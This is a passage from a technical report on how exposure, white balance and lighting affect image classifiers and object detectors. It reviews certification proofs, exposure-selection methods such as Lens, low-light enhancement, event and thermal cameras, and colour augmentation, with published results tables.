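A search can find a colour or lighting setting that causes an error, but only a proof can show that no such setting exists. Proofs are feasible for changes in brightness and contrast because one or two numbers describe the whole change.

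The toy unit from the second section illustrates the simplest kind of proof. Multiplying the exposure by a factor s changes its score from 1.6 − 1 to 1.6s − 1. For every s between 0.7 and 1, the score is at least 0.12, so no dimming in that range changes the answer. For a whole network, software calculates the range of possible outputs for each unit from the ranges in the layer before. These ranges widen with each layer until they are too wide for a proof, but splitting the exposure range into small pieces keeps them narrow. With ten pieces per setting, brightness and contrast together need 100 calculations, while the nine settings of the coloured triangle would need a billion. Semantify-NN, a method from 2020, lets existing software do these calculations by writing the alteration as extra layers in front of the network.

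Random smoothing takes the label that the network gives most often to many randomly altered copies of a picture, without calculating ranges through the layers. To test changes in exposure, the user changes each copy by a random number of stops, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. A change of a stops multiplies all linear pixel values by 2^a, so a change of a stops followed by one of b stops is the same as one of a + b. If an attacker has already changed the exposure by δ stops, the total changes in the copies therefore follow a normal distribution with mean δ and the same standard deviation.

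Suppose σ is one stop and the network labels 90 per cent of the copies "van". In the least favourable case, all the other answers lie at one end, among the 10 per cent of copies brightened by more than 1.28 stops. An attacker who brightens the picture pushes more copies past that point. If p is the original share of "van" answers, the share that remains is at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{|\delta|}{\sigma}\right)$$

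where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. With p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28. After a change of one stop, at least Φ(0.28), or 61 per cent, of the copies still produce "van". The share reaches one half at σ × 1.28, so no change of less than 1.28 stops, up or down, can alter the answer. In practice the user can run only a limited number of copies and must replace p with a cautious lower estimate, so the guarantee holds with a stated probability such as 99.9 per cent.

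Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures whose label is correct and guaranteed not to change anywhere in the permitted range. If 640 of 1,000 pictures were labelled correctly, with the label guaranteed for changes of up to one stop, certified accuracy at one stop would be 64 per cent. TSS, a 2021 method, applies this argument to combined changes of brightness and contrast, and to blur.

Geng and colleagues' networks without constants have a certified accuracy without smoothing, because dimming or brightening the input doesn't change their top class. The 73.8 per cent accuracy of their ResNet-50 on ImageNet is therefore also its worst-case accuracy over every positive brightness factor, apart from the effects of rounding and clipping. Rounding and clipping also limit the smoothing proof, because exposure changes no longer add together once the camera has discarded detail.

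Neither proof covers moving shadows. A shadow multiplies the values of some pixels and not others, and two successive shadows do not combine into a single shadow the way two exposure changes do. A shadow on the object alone flipped the toy unit's output even when the unit had no constant term. A proof about shadows would have to cover the position, direction, softness and depth of the shadow's edge, and how the edge bends over a solid object. A supplier's certificate for brightness is therefore no evidence of how a model will handle the shadows a fence casts in low sun.

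### Whether the attacks are practical

Projecting a pattern onto a road sign is probably impractical against a passing car in daylight. In the measured conditions, the projector was 70 centimetres from the object and the pattern took an hour to calculate. On the road, the distance is far greater, the camera moves, and daylight hides a faint pattern.

The objection is weaker for fixed indoor cameras. At a self-service till or a parcel scanner, the distance is often less than a metre, the room light is steady, and the customer or sender can take time to prepare. Attackers may not need a projector, because they can change the object's colours with paint or print. If nobody is watching the picture, they don't need to fool a person either. A worst-case test is worth running where someone could gain from a wrong label and can influence the light or the object.

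Such a test is also worthwhile without an attacker if the tester can try every setting that will occur. Suppose an inspection station has lamps that vary in brightness over two stops and in colour between two known whites. Forty-one steps of brightness and 21 of colour give 861 combinations. At 1,000 pictures a second, a computer can run all of them on 1,000 test pictures in about 14 minutes. The station's owner can then avoid the combination that gives the worst results. Small gaps remain between the steps, so the tester should use finer steps wherever the answers change.

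When no attacker is choosing the lighting, and it varies too much to test every condition, average accuracy is usually more useful than worst-case accuracy. A network that fails at one sun angle in 10,000 may have a worst-case accuracy of zero, but its operator would see few errors from that cause over a year.

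## Correcting exposure and colour before the network sees the image

Once tests show that lighting causes a network's errors, its owner can change the images, the training data or the network. Changing the images often leaves the network's weights as they are, which suits a buyer who can't retrain the product. The lamps and the camera are a sensible place to start, because they determine how much light the sensor collects, and software can only work with what the camera has recorded.

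### Letting the network choose the exposure

Auto-exposure caused a large share of the errors on the re-photographed ImageNet pictures. To avoid them, Baek and colleagues designed Lens, which photographs a scene at several settings, runs the network on every photograph and keeps the one on which the network is most confident. If x_p is the photograph taken at setting p and f(x_p) the network's list of class scores for it, Lens chooses

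$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p}\ \max_{c}\ \mathrm{softmax}\big(f(x_p)\big)_c$$

The inner maximum is the softmax confidence, and the outer one picks the setting. The method needs no labels or training. The table gives accuracy in per cent when Lens can choose from all 27 manual settings. "Fixed" again means one manual setting for all prints and screen photographs.

| Network | Prints, auto-exposure | Prints, fixed | Prints, Lens | Screen, auto-exposure | Screen, fixed | Screen, Lens |
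|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.6 | 38.2 | 43.3 | 32.1 | 49.5 | 78.6 |
| ResNet-50, heavy augmentation | 36.2 | 64.1 | 65.1 | 53.2 | 66.9 | 83.1 |
| OpenCLIP-h | 45.5 | 74.6 | 74.4 | 79.0 | 87.1 | 93.0 |
| DINOv2-g | 62.8 | 82.5 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 90.7 | 93.1 |
| Mean of 12 networks | 34.2 | 58.3 | 59.8 | 59.8 | 73.4 | 85.6 |

On prints, Lens more than doubles ResNet-50's accuracy and raises DINOv2-g's by 20 points. Most of that gain comes from turning off auto-exposure, since one fixed setting does nearly as well on average. Baek and colleagues used the test labels to help choose that setting, but they chose it for prints and screen photographs together, so the best setting for prints alone would do at least as well. Someone whose camera has a fixed view and steady lighting should therefore first try every setting on labelled pictures and lock the best one. Choosing a setting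 for each scene clearly helps on the screen photographs, where Lens beats the fixed setting by 12 points.

Capturing all 27 photographs takes 2.41 seconds, and capturing the 18 with the shortest exposures takes 0.16 seconds, counting only the shutter times (nine exposures each of 1/4, 1/60 and 1/1,000 of a second). A real camera will also need time to read out and store the pictures. With only those 18 photographs, ResNet-18 keeps nearly all of its gain on the bright screen. On prints, the smaller set raises accuracy from 13.1 to 25.1 per cent, compared with 34.6 for the full set, probably because the dimmer prints need the long exposures that it leaves out.

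Lens also requires the scene to stay still. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 3.4 metres in 2.41 seconds and 22 centimetres in 0.16 seconds, so Lens suits a parcel on a stationary conveyor belt better than a street.

Lens picks the wrong photograph whenever the network is more confident in a wrong answer than in a right one. If the network labels a well-exposed mug "mug" with a confidence of 0.60 and a nearly black photograph of it "spider" with 0.75, Lens keeps the black photograph. This can easily happen because ordinary networks tend to predict particular classes even when the image is completely black. ResNet-50 correctly labelled at least one of the 27 photographs for 63.1 per cent of the prints, but Lens chose a correctly labelled one for only 43.3 per cent. Baek and colleagues attribute the gap to overconfidence, though some of the correct labels were probably luck.

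A network's confidence is calibrated if, for example, 80 per cent of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.80 are right. Lens does not need exact calibration as long as confidence is usually higher on photographs the network labels correctly. An owner can check this by photographing labelled scenes at every setting and counting how often the most confident answer for a scene is wrong while the answer at another setting is right.

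The only detector results Baek and colleagues show are example pictures of dogs. For detectors, they replaced the classifier's confidence with the average confidence of all boxes that scored above 0.6. Missed objects don't lower this average, so an exposure that reveals one person at 0.95 would score higher than one that reveals five people at 0.85 each.

### Using several photographs, or learning to set the exposure

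*Measurement Plasticity* (Im, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents MVP, a method for CLIP that relies less on confidence. MVP computes the mean and variance of the encoder's internal values for each photograph and keeps the few photographs whose mean and variance are closest to those of ordinary ImageNet pictures. It then makes altered copies of these photographs and discards the copies on which CLIP is least certain. Each remaining copy gets one vote on the label.

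On prints, CLIP's accuracy was 37.7 per cent with auto-exposure, 61.1 with Lens and 67.3 with MVP. Part of MVP's lead over Lens comes from voting and other processing. The best combination of Lens with an existing method of adapting CLIP reached 65.2 per cent, about two points below MVP. MVP also takes its reference figures from ImageNet, the source of the test pictures, so anyone using it on other kinds of pictures should compute the figures from their own well-lit images.

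Im and colleagues also tried editing the brightness, saturation and hue of photographs taken on automatic settings to imitate other exposures. None of the seven adaptation methods they tested gained more than a tenth of a point of accuracy from this, and most lost accuracy. Editing a badly exposed photograph is evidently a poor substitute for taking another at a different exposure. Like Lens, MVP needs a still scene, and they recommend it for uses such as surveillance and inspection.

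A moving camera needs a method that sets the next exposure from the frames it already has. Simple auto-exposure does this by pushing the average brightness towards half of the maximum. In the version that *JOCA* (2025) uses for comparison, the exposure changes by the factor

$$k = \frac{0.5\,M_{\text{white}}}{I_{\text{mean}}}$$

where M_white is the highest possible value and I_mean the average of the image. The camera multiplies both the shutter time and the gain by √k. If the average is an eighth of the maximum, k is 4, so both double.

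The rule works badly when the object is much darker than the rest of the scene. If sky at 0.9 fills half of the frame and ground at 0.1 fills the other half, the average brightness is 0.5 and the camera changes nothing, even though people on the ground appear very dark. *JOCA* replaces the rule with a small network that takes the previous settings as input and controls shutter time and gain. The network and the camera's design are optimised together, using the detector's results.

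*ADEPT* (2026) applies a similar idea to estimating distances from a single camera. A predictor scores each frame, and the method uses recent scores to choose the next settings while the camera moves. Unlike Lens, it needs only one photograph at a time, but its results cover distance estimates, not how many more objects a detector would find.

### Giving the detector raw data

Raw data is recorded before gains, contrast curves and compression discard information. *ILLRAW* (2026) points out that raw values also stay linear, so exposure or white balance can still be corrected by simple multiplication.

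The finer steps between raw values help less than you would expect from the number of bits. In the simulated camera from the first section, whose pixels hold 10,000 electrons, a dark surface that yields 100 electrons has noise of about 11. At that level, a 14-bit file has steps of 0.6 electrons, and an ordinary 8-bit photograph with a tone curve has steps of about 7. Both are smaller than the noise, so rounding adds little error in either case.

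But an 8-bit file without a tone curve has steps of 39 electrons, which would wipe out most detail in such a surface. *Dark-ISP* (2025) warns that some studies of "raw" detection first reduce the data to 8 bits and so lose much of the benefit of using raw data. A buyer should ask what bit depth the detector's input has.

Ordinary detectors work poorly on raw sensor data because the values differ from those in their training images. In dim scenes most values fall in a narrow range near black, and the colour channels differ strongly before white balance. Recent methods therefore put a small trainable stage in front of the detector and train the two together. *Dark-ISP* adjusts a linear and a non-linear step to each image. *FreqAdapt* (Li and Li, 2026) chooses the processing by analysing the image's coarse and fine patterns. *SimROD* (2025) uses a simpler design that draws on the green channel,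 which carries more detail because most sensors have twice as many green filters as red or blue ones.

All three report better detection than earlier methods on raw test sets that include very dark scenes. *SimROD*, for example, outperforms two other raw-data methods, RAW-Adapter and DIAP. Comparisons between raw-data methods don't show how much raw data itself adds. A buyer could measure this by training the same detector twice, on raw files and on finished photographs from the same exposures, and comparing recall at each light level.

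Using raw data doesn't stop changes in light from causing errors either. *RAWild* (2026) includes a test of networks that assign every pixel to a class, such as road or wall. The score is the average overlap between predicted and true areas, where 1 is perfect. The largest network, given plain linear raw values, scored 0.455 at normal exposure, 0.440 when overexposed and 0.365 in low light. A raw file already contains photon noise and any clipping that occurred at the sensor.

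Sensors also differ in colour response and noise, so a detector trained on raw data from one camera may do worse on another's. *RAWild* is designed to reduce this dependence on the camera, but an owner who changes cameras should still repeat the tests.

### Equalising contrast and removing a colour cast

When only finished photographs are available, the oldest way to correct them is histogram equalisation, which spreads the pixel values more evenly over the full range. The simplest form replaces each value by 255 times the share of pixels that are no brighter. If 95 per cent of the pixels in a dark picture lie at or below level 62, that level becomes 242. This increases the differences between neighbouring dark values, but it also amplifies their noise. A common version, CLAHE, works on small tiles of the picture and limits how much it stretches the contrast in each.

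CLAHE, a local equalisation method, lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 76.7 to 74.5 in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. The network had also trained for five more epochs (passes through the training set) on processed pictures, so some of the small gain may come from the extra training. The result is from 2019, and there appears to be no newer test of CLAHE on ImageNet-C.

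Tests with a current detector suggest that CLAHE helps mainly against fog. In *Real-Time Diffusion Relighting as a Neural Sensor*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained YOLO26s on clear synthetic driving scenes and tested it in other conditions. CLAHE raised the detector's mAP50 in fog from 0.544 to 0.635 but changed it by no more than 0.001 in rain, under overcast skies and at sunset. In a simulated night drive, the car hit 34 per cent of the obstacles with CLAHE and 33 per cent without it.

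The best place to correct a colour cast is the camera's white balance. Photographing a grey card under the working lamps gives the right gain for each colour channel, and the owner can then lock those gains. Automatic white balance may correct for a large coloured object as if it were coloured light, so a red lorry that fills the frame could lose some of its red. Photographs that the camera has already processed need a fitted correction like Afifi and Brown's instead. No method can restore a colour that the lamp hardly emits. If the blue channel holds almost no signal, a large gain mostly amplifies noise.

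### Why a better-looking picture can be worse

Low-light enhancement brightens a dark picture, usually with a trained network. One widely used example, SCI, estimates how strongly each part of the scene is lit and divides the picture by that estimate. Eje and colleagues give the step as

$$\hat{R} = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{I}{L},\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

where I is the dark picture and L the estimated light. Suppose L is 0.2. A dark coat at 0.08 rises to 0.40, which looks much better, but its noise grows from 0.02 to 0.10 and the ratio between them stays the same. A nearby sign at 0.25 with letters at 0.30 becomes 1.25 and 1.5. Both clip to 1 and the letters disappear.

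Enhancers that also remove noise can instead smooth away the faint edges that a detector needs. Both kinds of enhancer can leave textures and colours absent from the detector's training pictures. In an example from *Towards Perfection* (2025), a detector labelled a crumpled piece of paper "cat" after three different enhancers had processed the picture.

Eje and colleagues applied SCI to their artificially darkened pictures of potholes and speed bumps without retraining the detectors. They also tried a "router" that chooses how to process each frame based on its average brightness. It leaves frames above 0.40 unchanged, moderately enhances those between 0.20 and 0.40, and removes noise from those below 0.20 before strongly enhancing them. The table gives mAP50.

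| Detector | Dusk: none | SCI | Router | Night: none | SCI | Router | Severe: none | SCI | Router |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | 0.861 | 0.722 | 0.847 | 0.612 | 0.679 | 0.657 | 0.324 | 0.387 | 0.338 |
| YOLOv12n | 0.867 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 0.570 | 0.601 | 0.577 | 0.305 | 0.368 | 0.294 |
| YOLOv8n | 0.855 | 0.713 | 0.836 | 0.590 | 0.582 | 0.554 | 0.268 | 0.282 | 0.218 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.755 | 0.523 | 0.687 | 0.548 | 0.442 | 0.407 | 0.215 | 0.208 | 0.163 |

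At dusk, SCI lowered every detector's score by 16 to 31 per cent. Dusk alone had lowered the scores very little, so enhancement had much more room to worsen them than to improve them. At night, SCI helped RT-DETR and YOLOv12n, made almost no difference to YOLOv8n and harmed Faster R-CNN.

The router avoids most of the damage at dusk, but leaving those frames alone would have been better. In severe darkness, the router does worse than SCI alone for all four detectors. Its added noise removal may be the cause, but Eje and colleagues didn't test that step separately. They set the limits from brightness alone, not detection scores. An owner with labelled pictures can do better by turning enhancement on only at light levels where it raises their own detector's score.

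Enhancement also takes time. On a Jetson Nano, a small computer for use in vehicles, strong enhancement cut YOLOv8n's speed from 26 to 14 frames per second.

Enhancement has a smaller effect on real dark photographs. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AMIEOD*, trained and tested YOLOv3 on ExDark, Loh and Chan's collection of dim photographs. Its mAP50 was 76.5 per cent without enhancement and ranged from 75.7 to 77.1 per cent across four separate enhancers. A detector trained on dark pictures thus seems to gain almost nothing from separate enhancement.

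Training the enhancer together with the detector helped more, because training then adjusts the enhancer to reduce detection errors. SCI scored 76.6 per cent as a separate step and 77.4 after joint training. Huang and colleagues' own system, which chooses between the original picture and three enhanced versions, reached 82.1 per cent. Its gain was 5.6 points with YOLOv3 but only 0.5 with YOLOv7 and 1.5 with a version of YOLOv9, so newer detectors will probably gain less.

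### Relighting with a generative model

Xu and colleagues use an image generator with four billion parameters to redraw a dark picture under neutral, even light. They report a mean AP of 87.1 per cent on ExDark, 10.5 points above the best of six enhancers.

It is unclear whether this comparison is like for like. Xu and colleagues state that they trained YOLOv3 on relit pictures for this test, but also that they evaluated all methods with YOLO26s, a much newer detector. The comparison has no row for unenhanced pictures. Huang and colleagues' score of 76.5 per cent for YOLOv3 can partly stand in for one, since the two studies divide ExDark almost identically. If Xu and colleagues did use YOLOv3, relighting added roughly ten points, far more than any separate enhancer. If they used YOLO26s, some of the gain comes from the newer detector. Training one detector on the original pictures and again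 on the relit ones, with the same settings, would show how much relighting adds.

The detector tested on the synthetic driving scenes had not been trained on relit images. Relighting raised its mAP50 from 0.544 to 0.807 in fog, but lowered it from 0.907 to 0.812 under overcast skies and from 0.905 to 0.810 at sunset. Xu and colleagues therefore propose relighting only when the detector's highest confidence falls below 0.3, and stopping when it rises above 0.5. Under this rule, a single well-lit car detected with high confidence would prevent relighting even if the detector missed a pedestrian in the dark beside it.

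The simulated drives are weak evidence that relighting prevents collisions. At sunset, the car hit an average of 29.8 obstacles per lap without relighting and 19.4 with it. But in the test of the trigger, continuous relighting at sunset gave 30.4 collisions per lap. Xu and colleagues don't explain the difference between 19.4 and 30.4. They tested the trigger only on recorded data, so it could not have changed how the car drove.

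A generator can also add details that were not in the original image. Xu and colleagues found altered lettering and unnatural textures, and they warn that relighting could shift the edge of an obstacle or remove a faint one. A detector may therefore draw a box around something the generator added. Anyone who uses relighting should keep the original frame and check important detections against it or another sensor.

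### Event cameras and thermal cameras

An event camera has no common exposure for the whole picture. Each pixel reports when the logarithm of its brightness changes by more than a set amount. Dimming the whole scene by a factor s leaves such changes the same:

$$\log(sI_2) - \log(sI_1) = \log I_2 - \log I_1$$

Such cameras have a dynamic range of over 120 decibels, or about 20 stops, twice as many as an ordinary camera. Feng and Zhou compared the two kinds of camera on driving scenes recorded through a shared optical path. They ran YOLOv8x on the ordinary pictures and EvRT-DETR on the events. The table gives the strict version of AP in per cent.

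| Light | Ordinary camera | Event camera | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low light | 21.3 | 27.2 | 27.8 |
| Overexposed | 23.8 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Well lit | 39.7 | 42.0 | 44.7 |

The advantage in low light is clear, with a 95 per cent interval of 3.5 to 10.8 points. At fixed thresholds, the event camera's detector also found 69 per cent of the people in low light, while the ordinary camera's detector found 38 per cent. The labels may somewhat favour the event camera, because in poor light the annotators drew their boxes on images reconstructed from events. The advantage also depends on the detector, as SMamba, another event-based detector, scored 19.4 in low light, below the ordinary camera.

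Combining the sensors gave the best score in every kind of light. Feng and Zhou pooled the boxes from both sensors and, where two overlapped strongly, kept the one with the higher confidence score. This needs no retraining, but false alarms from either sensor remain.

Event cameras fail when the signal is both weak and noisy. On brighter scenes, EvRT-DETR's AP was 42.7. It fell to 29.9 when Feng and Zhou removed 70 per cent of the events, and to 38.4 when they added light noise. With both changes it fell to 13.9, a much larger drop than the two separate losses combined. Dark scenes also combine a weak signal with noise, and flickering lamps add more unwanted events.

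These recordings come from a moving car, so even parked vehicles produce events. A person lying still in front of a fixed event camera produces hardly any, so detecting motionless people at a site with such a camera requires a second sensor.

Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that objects give off, so they work without visible light. Huang and colleagues offer indirect evidence that they could help detect people. In M3FD, a collection of paired visible and infrared pictures, many pedestrians stand out in infrared but are hard to see in the visible pictures. Detectors that used only the visible pictures scored about 80 per cent AP on people and around 90 per cent on most other classes. People may be harder to detect for other reasons, though, and the gap doesn't show how well a thermal detector would perform. People also stand out less in infrared when the background is close to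 body temperature.

### Withholding the output outside the tested range

Below some light level, there may be no available correction that is good enough. The system should then report that the image is too dark, instead of showing a frame without boxes.

Image brightness is a poor measure of the light in the scene, because auto-exposure hides the difference. The camera's settings reveal it. With average linear pixel value Y, lens opening f/N, shutter time t and ISO value S, the light in the scene is proportional to

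$$\frac{Y\,N^2}{t\,S}$$

If two pictures have the same average brightness and lens opening, but the camera took one at 1/1,000 of a second and ISO 250 and the other at 1/60 of a second and ISO 16,000, the second scene had about a thousandth of the light, a difference of ten stops. A separate light meter can also measure the light in a scene if it points at the area where the objects are.

The limit should come from the detector's recall. In this invented example, the user needs a recall of at least 0.80:

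| Light on the ground | Recall | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 lux | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 30 lux | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| 10 lux | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| 3 lux | 0.62 | 0.57 |

The limit should be 30 lux, since at 10 lux the true recall could be below 0.80. The system could withhold its output below 30 lux and restore it only above 40 lux, to stop it from flickering on and off.

Glare needs its own limit, because a low sun can ruin a picture at any light level. Feng and Zhou class a frame as overexposed if at least 10 per cent of its pixels are above level 250, which is a reasonable starting point. Checking each region of the frame separately also catches a dark corner in a bright scene. No one appears to have published a test of a detector with such limits. The closest work is Eje and colleagues' router, which uses brightness to choose how to process an image but never withholds the result.

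### Choosing a correction

| Fault | How to recognise it | First step | If that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | Many pixels at the top or bottom of the range | Change the exposure, or take several if the scene is still | A sensor with a wider range, or an event camera for moving scenes |
| Noise, with room for a longer exposure | Grain at a high ISO and a short shutter time | Lengthen the shutter time or open the lens | Average several frames of a still scene, or train an enhancer with the detector |
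| Colour cast | A white or grey surface looks tinted | Set and lock the white balance under the working lamps | A fitted correction, or a lamp with a fuller spectrum |
| Too few photons | Grain even at the longest shutter time that movement allows | Add light | A thermal or event camera, and withhold the output below the tested limit |

When several faults occur together, the owner should deal with clipping first, because no later step can recover the lost values. The next steps are to correct the amount of light, then the colour, and to apply enhancement last. The owner should also test each step on well-lit pictures, and switch it off wherever it lowers the score.

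## Training on a wider range of light and colour

Anyone who can retrain the network can use training pictures with a wider range of light and colour. Photographing every object in every kind of light takes too long, so most people alter their existing pictures and keep the labels, a method called augmentation. Unlike low-light enhancement, augmentation adds no processing time once the network is in use. Its results depend heavily on the choice of alterations, and poorly chosen ones can train the network to ignore information it needs.

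### Colour jitter

The most common method, colour jitter, randomly changes the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of each training picture. A picture of a bee might be slightly darker in one pass through the training set and slightly redder in the next, but it is always labelled "bee".

Training usually alters brightness and colour only within narrow ranges. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, 2026) reports that LeRobot, a software package for training robots, by default multiplies brightness by 0.8 to 1.2 and saturation by 0.5 to 1.5, and shifts hue by up to 18 degrees either way. If the brightness factor acts on stored pixel values, it covers about 0.7 stops of darkening and 0.6 stops of brightening. The mildest darkening in Vinaykumar and Kamasani's drone test is 1.6 stops. A buyer should therefore ask which alterations were used in training and how large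 they were.

*Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) compared 40 ways of altering training images, using ResNet-50 models trained on a 100-class version of ImageNet. Darkening raised accuracy on unfamiliar test images the most, and brightening ranked eighth. The paper infers that most ImageNet pictures were taken in a similar range of light. The ranking is based on general robustness, so it doesn't show how much training on darkened images helps a model classify pictures taken in the dark.

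Like the edits used in testing, colour jitter does not add shadows or the grain of a photograph taken in dim light. Afifi and Brown object that jitter often produces colours that rarely occur in real photographs, such as green skin or purple grass, and that it poorly matches the colour casts caused by a wrong white-balance setting.

### AugMix and DeepAugment

A network can memorise the particular alterations it was trained on, so later methods use more varied ones. *AugMix* (2019) sends each picture through several chains of simple operations and blends the results with random weights. If a pixel of 0.50 becomes 0.10 in one chain and 0.70 in another, weights of 0.4 and 0.6 give a blended value of 0.46. The blended picture usually stays recognisable, whereas a single long chain can ruin it.

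AugMix also penalises the network for giving different answers to versions of the same picture. With the original and two altered copies, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\sum_{k} p_{i,k}\,\log\frac{p_{i,k}}{m_k}$$

where p_{i,k} is the softmax output for class k on version i, and m_k is the mean of the three outputs for that class. The penalty is zero when all three versions get identical outputs. The ordinary training loss still has to make those outputs correct.

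*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeepAugment, a method for making distorted copies of training images. It runs each image through a network that normally reproduces or enlarges images, and disrupts that network as it runs, for instance by setting some of its weights to zero or reversing their signs. The output shows the same object with odd colours and textures. The classifier then trains on the originals and two distorted copies of each.

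The 2020 version of *The Many Faces of Robustness* includes separate ImageNet-C scores for each corruption. The table shows them as percentage error rates, converted using AlexNet's error rates as before.

| Training of the ResNet-50 | Unaltered | Brightness | Contrast | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9 | 32 | 61 | 76.7 |
| DeepAugment | 23.3 | 29 | 52 | 60.4 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2 | 29 | 41 | 53.6 |

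Together, the two methods remove a third of the errors on low-contrast pictures but only about a tenth of those on brightened ones. Neither method uses the ImageNet-C corruptions in training, so the gain on low-contrast pictures came from training on other alterations. Newer encoders such as DINOv3 now do far better.

Hu and colleagues also found that AugMix made a ResNet-50 more accurate in their brightness test. The AugMix network was more accurate than ResNet-RS-50, an improved version of ResNet-50, up to B = 4 on their scale (stored values multiplied by 1.4), and less accurate above that level. The better choice therefore depends on how overexposed the pictures will be.

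Hendrycks and colleagues later tested several methods on real photographs and found none that helped with every kind of change. Every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on 1,000 blurry pictures from the web. A network trained on pictures of North American shopfronts misclassified 27 per cent of new pictures from North America and 57 per cent of pictures from France. AugMix lowered the French error rate only slightly, from 57 to 55 per cent, and DeepAugment raised it from 57 to 59 per cent. None of these tests isolated a change in lighting, so the blur result only suggests by analogy that gains on ImageNet-C might carry over to real dim scenes.

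### Imitating the camera's colour errors

A more targeted method trains the network on the colour errors that cameras make. Afifi and Brown used their white-balance emulator to make ten tinted copies of each training picture, and compared this with two kinds of jitter. One shifted the red, green and blue values separately, and the other changed hue, saturation and value. They trained AlexNet on CIFAR-100 and SegNet, which labels every pixel of a scene, on the ADE20K collection. All the networks trained for the same number of steps. The table gives the percentage of pictures or pixels labelled correctly.

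| Training pictures | CIFAR-100, original | CIFAR-100, tinted | ADE20K, original | ADE20K, tinted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 76.8 | 52.6 | 60.3 | 55.7 |
| Hue, saturation and value jitter | 72.2 | 61.3 | 58.3 | 53.6 |
| Red, green and blue jitter | 72.3 | 64.5 | 54.4 | 53.4 |
| Emulated white-balance errors | 73.5 | 67.0 | 59.7 | 58.1 |

On CIFAR-100, training with the emulated colour errors raised accuracy on tinted pictures by 14.4 points. Jittering the red, green and blue channels raised it by 11.9 points, although the resulting colours are less realistic. Every kind of augmentation lowered accuracy on the original pictures by 3 to 5 points.

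On ADE20K, both kinds of jitter lowered the share of correctly labelled pixels, even in tinted scenes. Perhaps colour matters more for telling grass from earth or sky from water. A second score, the overlap between predicted and true areas, rose slightly with jitter, so the harm is less certain than it appears from the table. Training on the emulated errors improved both scores.

In the first test, the same emulator made the tints for training and testing, which favours the last row. Afifi and Brown acknowledge this, so they ran a second test on 518 raw files showing objects from the CIFAR-10 classes. They processed the files in Adobe Camera Raw at correct and incorrect white-balance settings, which imitates a camera closely and doesn't involve the emulator. They also tried correcting the tinted pictures before classification. The table gives AlexNet's accuracy in per cent.

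| Training pictures | Correct white balance | Wrong white balance | Wrong, then corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 79.2 | 73.4 | 77.2 |
| Colour-corrected | 78.4 | 75.7 | 78.4 |
| Hue, saturation and value jitter | 79.0 | 77.1 | 77.9 |
| Red, green and blue jitter | 79.1 | 77.9 | 78.3 |
| Emulated white-balance errors | 79.9 | 78.8 | 78.7 |

With ordinary training, the wrong setting lowered accuracy by 5.8 points. The same kind of network lost 13.6 points on emulated tints of the CIFAR-10 test pictures, so the emulated test may overstate both the problem and the benefit of training on a wider range of colour. The two sets of pictures also differ in other ways.

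Correcting the test pictures recovers 3.8 of the 5.8 points without retraining, so it is a reasonable choice for a buyer who can't change the network. Training on emulated errors recovers 5.4 points, and correcting the pictures as well adds nothing. Training with red, green and blue jitter recovers 4.5 points. The difference of about a point between the two training methods could be due to chance, because the thousands of test renderings come from so few raw files.

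Making tinted copies of ten 12-megapixel pictures takes about one second on an Nvidia Titan X graphics card. Apparently no one has published the same comparison for current networks. An owner who already uses moderate jitter may have little loss left under wrong white-balance settings, and should measure it before adding the emulator.

### Darkened pictures for detectors

Vinaykumar and Kamasani continued training each of their SARD drone detectors on a set that contained every picture twice, once unaltered and once darkened by 1.60 or 2.94 stops. They left out the darkening of 4.47 stops, at which none of the detectors had found anyone. They then used clean pictures to choose a new threshold for each detector and repeated all the tests.

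| Detector | Recall at −4.47 stops, before | After | mAP50 at −4.47 stops, after | Mean change of recall in 24 other conditions | Conditions worse by over 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.000 | 0.121 | 0.152 | +0.037 | 0 |
| RT-DETR | 0.000 | 0.059 | 0.134 | −0.043 | 17 |
| YOLOv11 | 0.000 | 0.188 | 0.368 | −0.019 | 8 |

Some of what the detectors learned carried over to deeper darkness, but even YOLOv11 still missed four people in five. Its mAP50 implies that it would find at least 37 per cent of the people at some lower confidence threshold, about twice as many as at the threshold chosen on clean pictures. A lower threshold would have helped little before retraining, but an owner could now test a separate one for night flights, as long as the report also gives the number of false alarms.

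The other conditions include smoke, glare, rain and blur. RT-DETR lost recall in most of them, by up to 0.116, and its recall on clean pictures fell by 0.030. Faster R-CNN improved on average. The experiment didn't include detectors given the same extra training on unaltered pictures alone, so it doesn't establish that the darkened pictures caused these side effects. Some of Faster R-CNN's gain may come from longer training.

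The retrained YOLOv11 found 4 of the 759 people in 300 real night pictures from VisDrone, compared with 2 before retraining. The difference is far too small to count as an improvement. Vinaykumar and Kamasani conclude that the training does not transfer to real night images, but the lack of a daytime control weakens this conclusion too.

Real dark photographs are safer training material than artificially darkened ones, because their noise, blur and lamps don't have to be simulated. The owner of a fixed camera could label a few hundred of its night frames, keeping all the frames from some nights for testing. Artificial darkening can then supply the light levels missing from those frames.

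### Rendered light

Rendered images can include the shadows and reflections that image edits leave out. In *Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation*, Zhu, Pochimireddy and colleagues (2026) moved a simulated camera through a virtual house and rendered the view at each of 102,197 points under ten kinds of light.

Zhu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on these pictures by contrastive learning, which needs no object labels. The network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and training makes the lists similar for neighbouring views and different for unrelated ones. Since the neighbouring views had different lighting, this rewarded the network for ignoring light. They then added a second task, in which an eighth of the numbers had to be similar for pictures in the same kind of light, whatever the pictures showed.

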